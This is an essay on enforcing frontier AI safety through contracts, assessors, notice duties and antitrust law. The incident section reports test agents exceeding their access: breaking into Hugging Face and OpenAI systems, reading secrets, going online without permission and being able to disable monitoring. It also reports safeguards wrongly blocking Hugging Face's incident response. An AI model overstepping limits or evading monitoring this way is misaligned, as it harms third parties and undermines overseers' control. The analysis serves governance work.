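The arrangement fails if releasing a model early is valuable enough. Suppose skipping the tests would also let the developer release a model two months early, earning it another $1.5 billion. It would then gain $1.8 billion from the violation, more than all three penalties combined, so it would break the rules even if the assessor were certain to catch it. The government's part is also unreliable. In 2026 the Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove safety terms from a contract.

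The cloud company may be more useful as a source of evidence. It can recognise a large training run but, as Heim and colleagues point out, it would need access to the developer's code and data to confirm that the developer ran a particular safety test. An assessor could check the safety test instead, and use the cloud company's records to look for a training run that the developer had not declared.

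### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that such a clause would have to cover models used only inside a company. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while looking for ways to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. A check before public release would therefore not have covered it.

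*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found that they had gained access to five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models or data.

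OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July after agents had caused an outage, made repairs and resumed testing. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems within days.

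No public contract seems to have required OpenAI to detect this behaviour. Its usage policy applies to customers and doesn't cover its own experiments. A cloud company's standard terms usually ban attacks on other people's systems, but they rarely specify how a customer should monitor its own tests.

The clause in the invented contract would have helped here. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the software. Still, an assessor could easily have noticed that OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring.

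A duty to give notice would have worked only with the right trigger. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company found and contained the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and notified Hugging Face and the public by the next day.

OpenAI would probably have met a contractual deadline to give notice within 24 hours of learning about the victim. But if the deadline had run from the first unauthorised internet access that its staff noticed, an insurer or assessor would have heard about the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. Contracts for AI safety should therefore require notice when a safeguard fails, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

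A right to stop the test would have been harder to use, because a cloud company would first have had to learn about the June alert and then overrule a customer whose own staff thought the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI later paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

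The safeguards on commercial AI models did take effect during the incident, but they hindered the victim. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack data, so Hugging Face had to run a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A usage policy needs a quick way to make exceptions for people responding to an emergency.

Public law offered a remedy that did not depend on a contract. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law, the same statute that Genesco and Epic had used, and also accused the company of creating a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

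California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation of the statute. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, far less than the restaurant company Landry's had to pay for its card breach. But the court could count violations differently, and California is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and an order requiring the company to change its practices. The order could matter most, because it could protect people who have no contract with OpenAI.

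OpenAI has a reasonable complaint about being singled out, but a problem that several developers share is a reason to set a common rule rather than let each one decide how closely to monitor its tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

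Any such rule should also cover what happens afterwards. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent investigation of the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators need to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. A contract could require the developer to preserve its records and give investigators access, so that investigators would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

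### When cooperation becomes an illegal boycott

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A cloud company acting alone can usually choose its customers and safety terms. But if three cloud companies agree to turn away any developer that fails a test, a rejected developer can accuse them of a boycott and sue for three times its losses.

Companies that agree to restrict competition can break antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against a guild of dress designers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their work. The guild had its own tribunals and fines, and the Court objected that it was acting as an "extra-governmental agency". In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A group of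 AI companies could expect a similar response if it argued that competition itself was too dangerous.

The Court was more tolerant in 1985, when it held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal, but it suggested it would be stricter with a group that had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. This is a problem for AI safety because a joint ban on selling computing power would work only if developers couldn't get it elsewhere, and that degree of control could lead a court to treat the ban more strictly.

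The card industry offers a partial solution, since the networks share a security standard but each decides for itself whether to punish a violation. Cloud companies and insurers could similarly adopt a common AI standard without agreeing on whom to refuse. That would be easier to defend than a joint blacklist, especially if an open standards body wrote the text, but it would not solve the problem of who goes first.

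The issue reached court in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and cooperate on safety. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman added that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before they began.

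Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking the government for safety rules or an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that they built the case from the companies' public statements.

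Those statements may not be enough, because several executives can agree that slower progress would be safer without agreeing to slow down together. The clearest commitment was Amodei's promise, which Altman matched, to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. But the subscribers would find it hard to show that better inspections had made ChatGPT worse. Private messages between the companies could strengthen their claim, as internal documents did in Apple's case.

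No waiver had been announced by early December, and the government seems unlikely to grant one soon. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies want protection from competitors. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

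These critics have a point about a broad exemption, which could let the largest developers protect their lead. A waiver for safety conversations alone would be much less dangerous. It would let companies discuss a new kind of attack or a failed safeguard, for example, but not agree on release dates.

Companies may not need even that. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan and say whether it intends to bring a challenge, but its answer does not stop customers from suing. A 2004 law limits damages against standards bodies that notify the government of their work, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

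In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow down for safety reasons needs special protection, or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. New guidance may help to answer that. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Until the update is issued, companies are safest if they share technical information about risks and each adopt standards on their own. An agreement to limit training or delay new models is much riskier without a law that permits or requires it.

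### Which safety requirements suit a contract?

A contract works best when both sides can tell whether someone has broken it and at least one has a reason to enforce it. Safety requirements for frontier developers vary widely on both points.

| Requirement | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security for model weights | Good | An assessor can inspect the controls |
| Monitoring and records of risky tests | Good | An assessor can see whether the monitoring is running |
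| Prompt notice of incidents | Good | The contract can set a clear trigger and deadline |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Partial | A contract can require a test, but there is little agreement on a passing result |
| Limits on how customers use a model | Partial | They work on the developer's own service but not after a download |
| An outsider's right to stop a test or training run | Partial | It is easy to write but expensive to use |
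| Industry-wide limits on training | Poor | Some developers are out of reach, and a joint limit may be illegal |
| The acceptable risk of a catastrophe | Poor | Most of the people at risk have no say in the contract |

Security is the part of AI safety that most closely matches the card standard. An assessor can check who has access to the weights and whether they must use two-factor authentication. Protection against foreign spies is harder to judge, and RAND's plan for government standards includes break-in tests by government experts.

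Monitoring is almost as easy to check, though it also has to work when a model tries to get around it. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's discovery that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. A good clause would therefore require testing the monitoring and keeping records that the agents could not change.

Incident notice depends on both of these. If California's figures are right, OpenAI knew about three times as many incidents as it disclosed. An assessor who could read the company's records could have noticed the gap, but a customer who received only the notices could not.

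These requirements address serious dangers, including stolen weights and unmonitored agents, and the July incident began with an ordinary gap in monitoring. But they are also the easiest requirements to enforce, and they may not be the most important. A developer could pass every security check and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Target had a valid certificate when thieves began stealing its customers' card data, and a pass would likewise not prove that a model is safe.

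Capability tests are only a partial fit because an assessor can confirm that a test took place but may not know what result is safe. A contract could still require the developer to run the test, show an outsider the full results and explain its decision in writing. These requirements would be useful even before everyone agrees on a threshold, which the parties could add later.

Limits on customers mostly depend on the developer running the model itself. A right to stop work has a different weakness, because its holder may lose too much by using it. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused its own training after the July incident and again in September, when more agents escaped. A developer may therefore be willing to stop, but an outsider's right to stop work matters most when the developer is unwilling. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly suggest testing such a right under independent observation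 before anyone needs to rely on it.

Industry-wide limits need a public law. A contract can't bind a developer that has its own data centres and few outside customers, and a group of companies that tried to force it to comply could face an antitrust suit. How much catastrophic risk to accept is also a political question, as Hadfield and Clark argue. A cloud company and a developer might both accept a small chance of disaster in return for large profits, even though other people would bear most of the harm.

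The best argument for trying contracts anyway is that a suitable law may take years. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied 50 older ways of holding people to account and found that nearly all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. For example, banking supervision started as an agreement among banks before it became law. The researchers see contracts as a middle step between publishing safety decisions and passing a statute.

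Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they studied mechanisms that survived. It does not show how many private rules failed, or how often companies used one to argue that a law was unnecessary. But private promises can lead to public duties. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear, so developers' vague wording may protect them from the state as well as from their customers.
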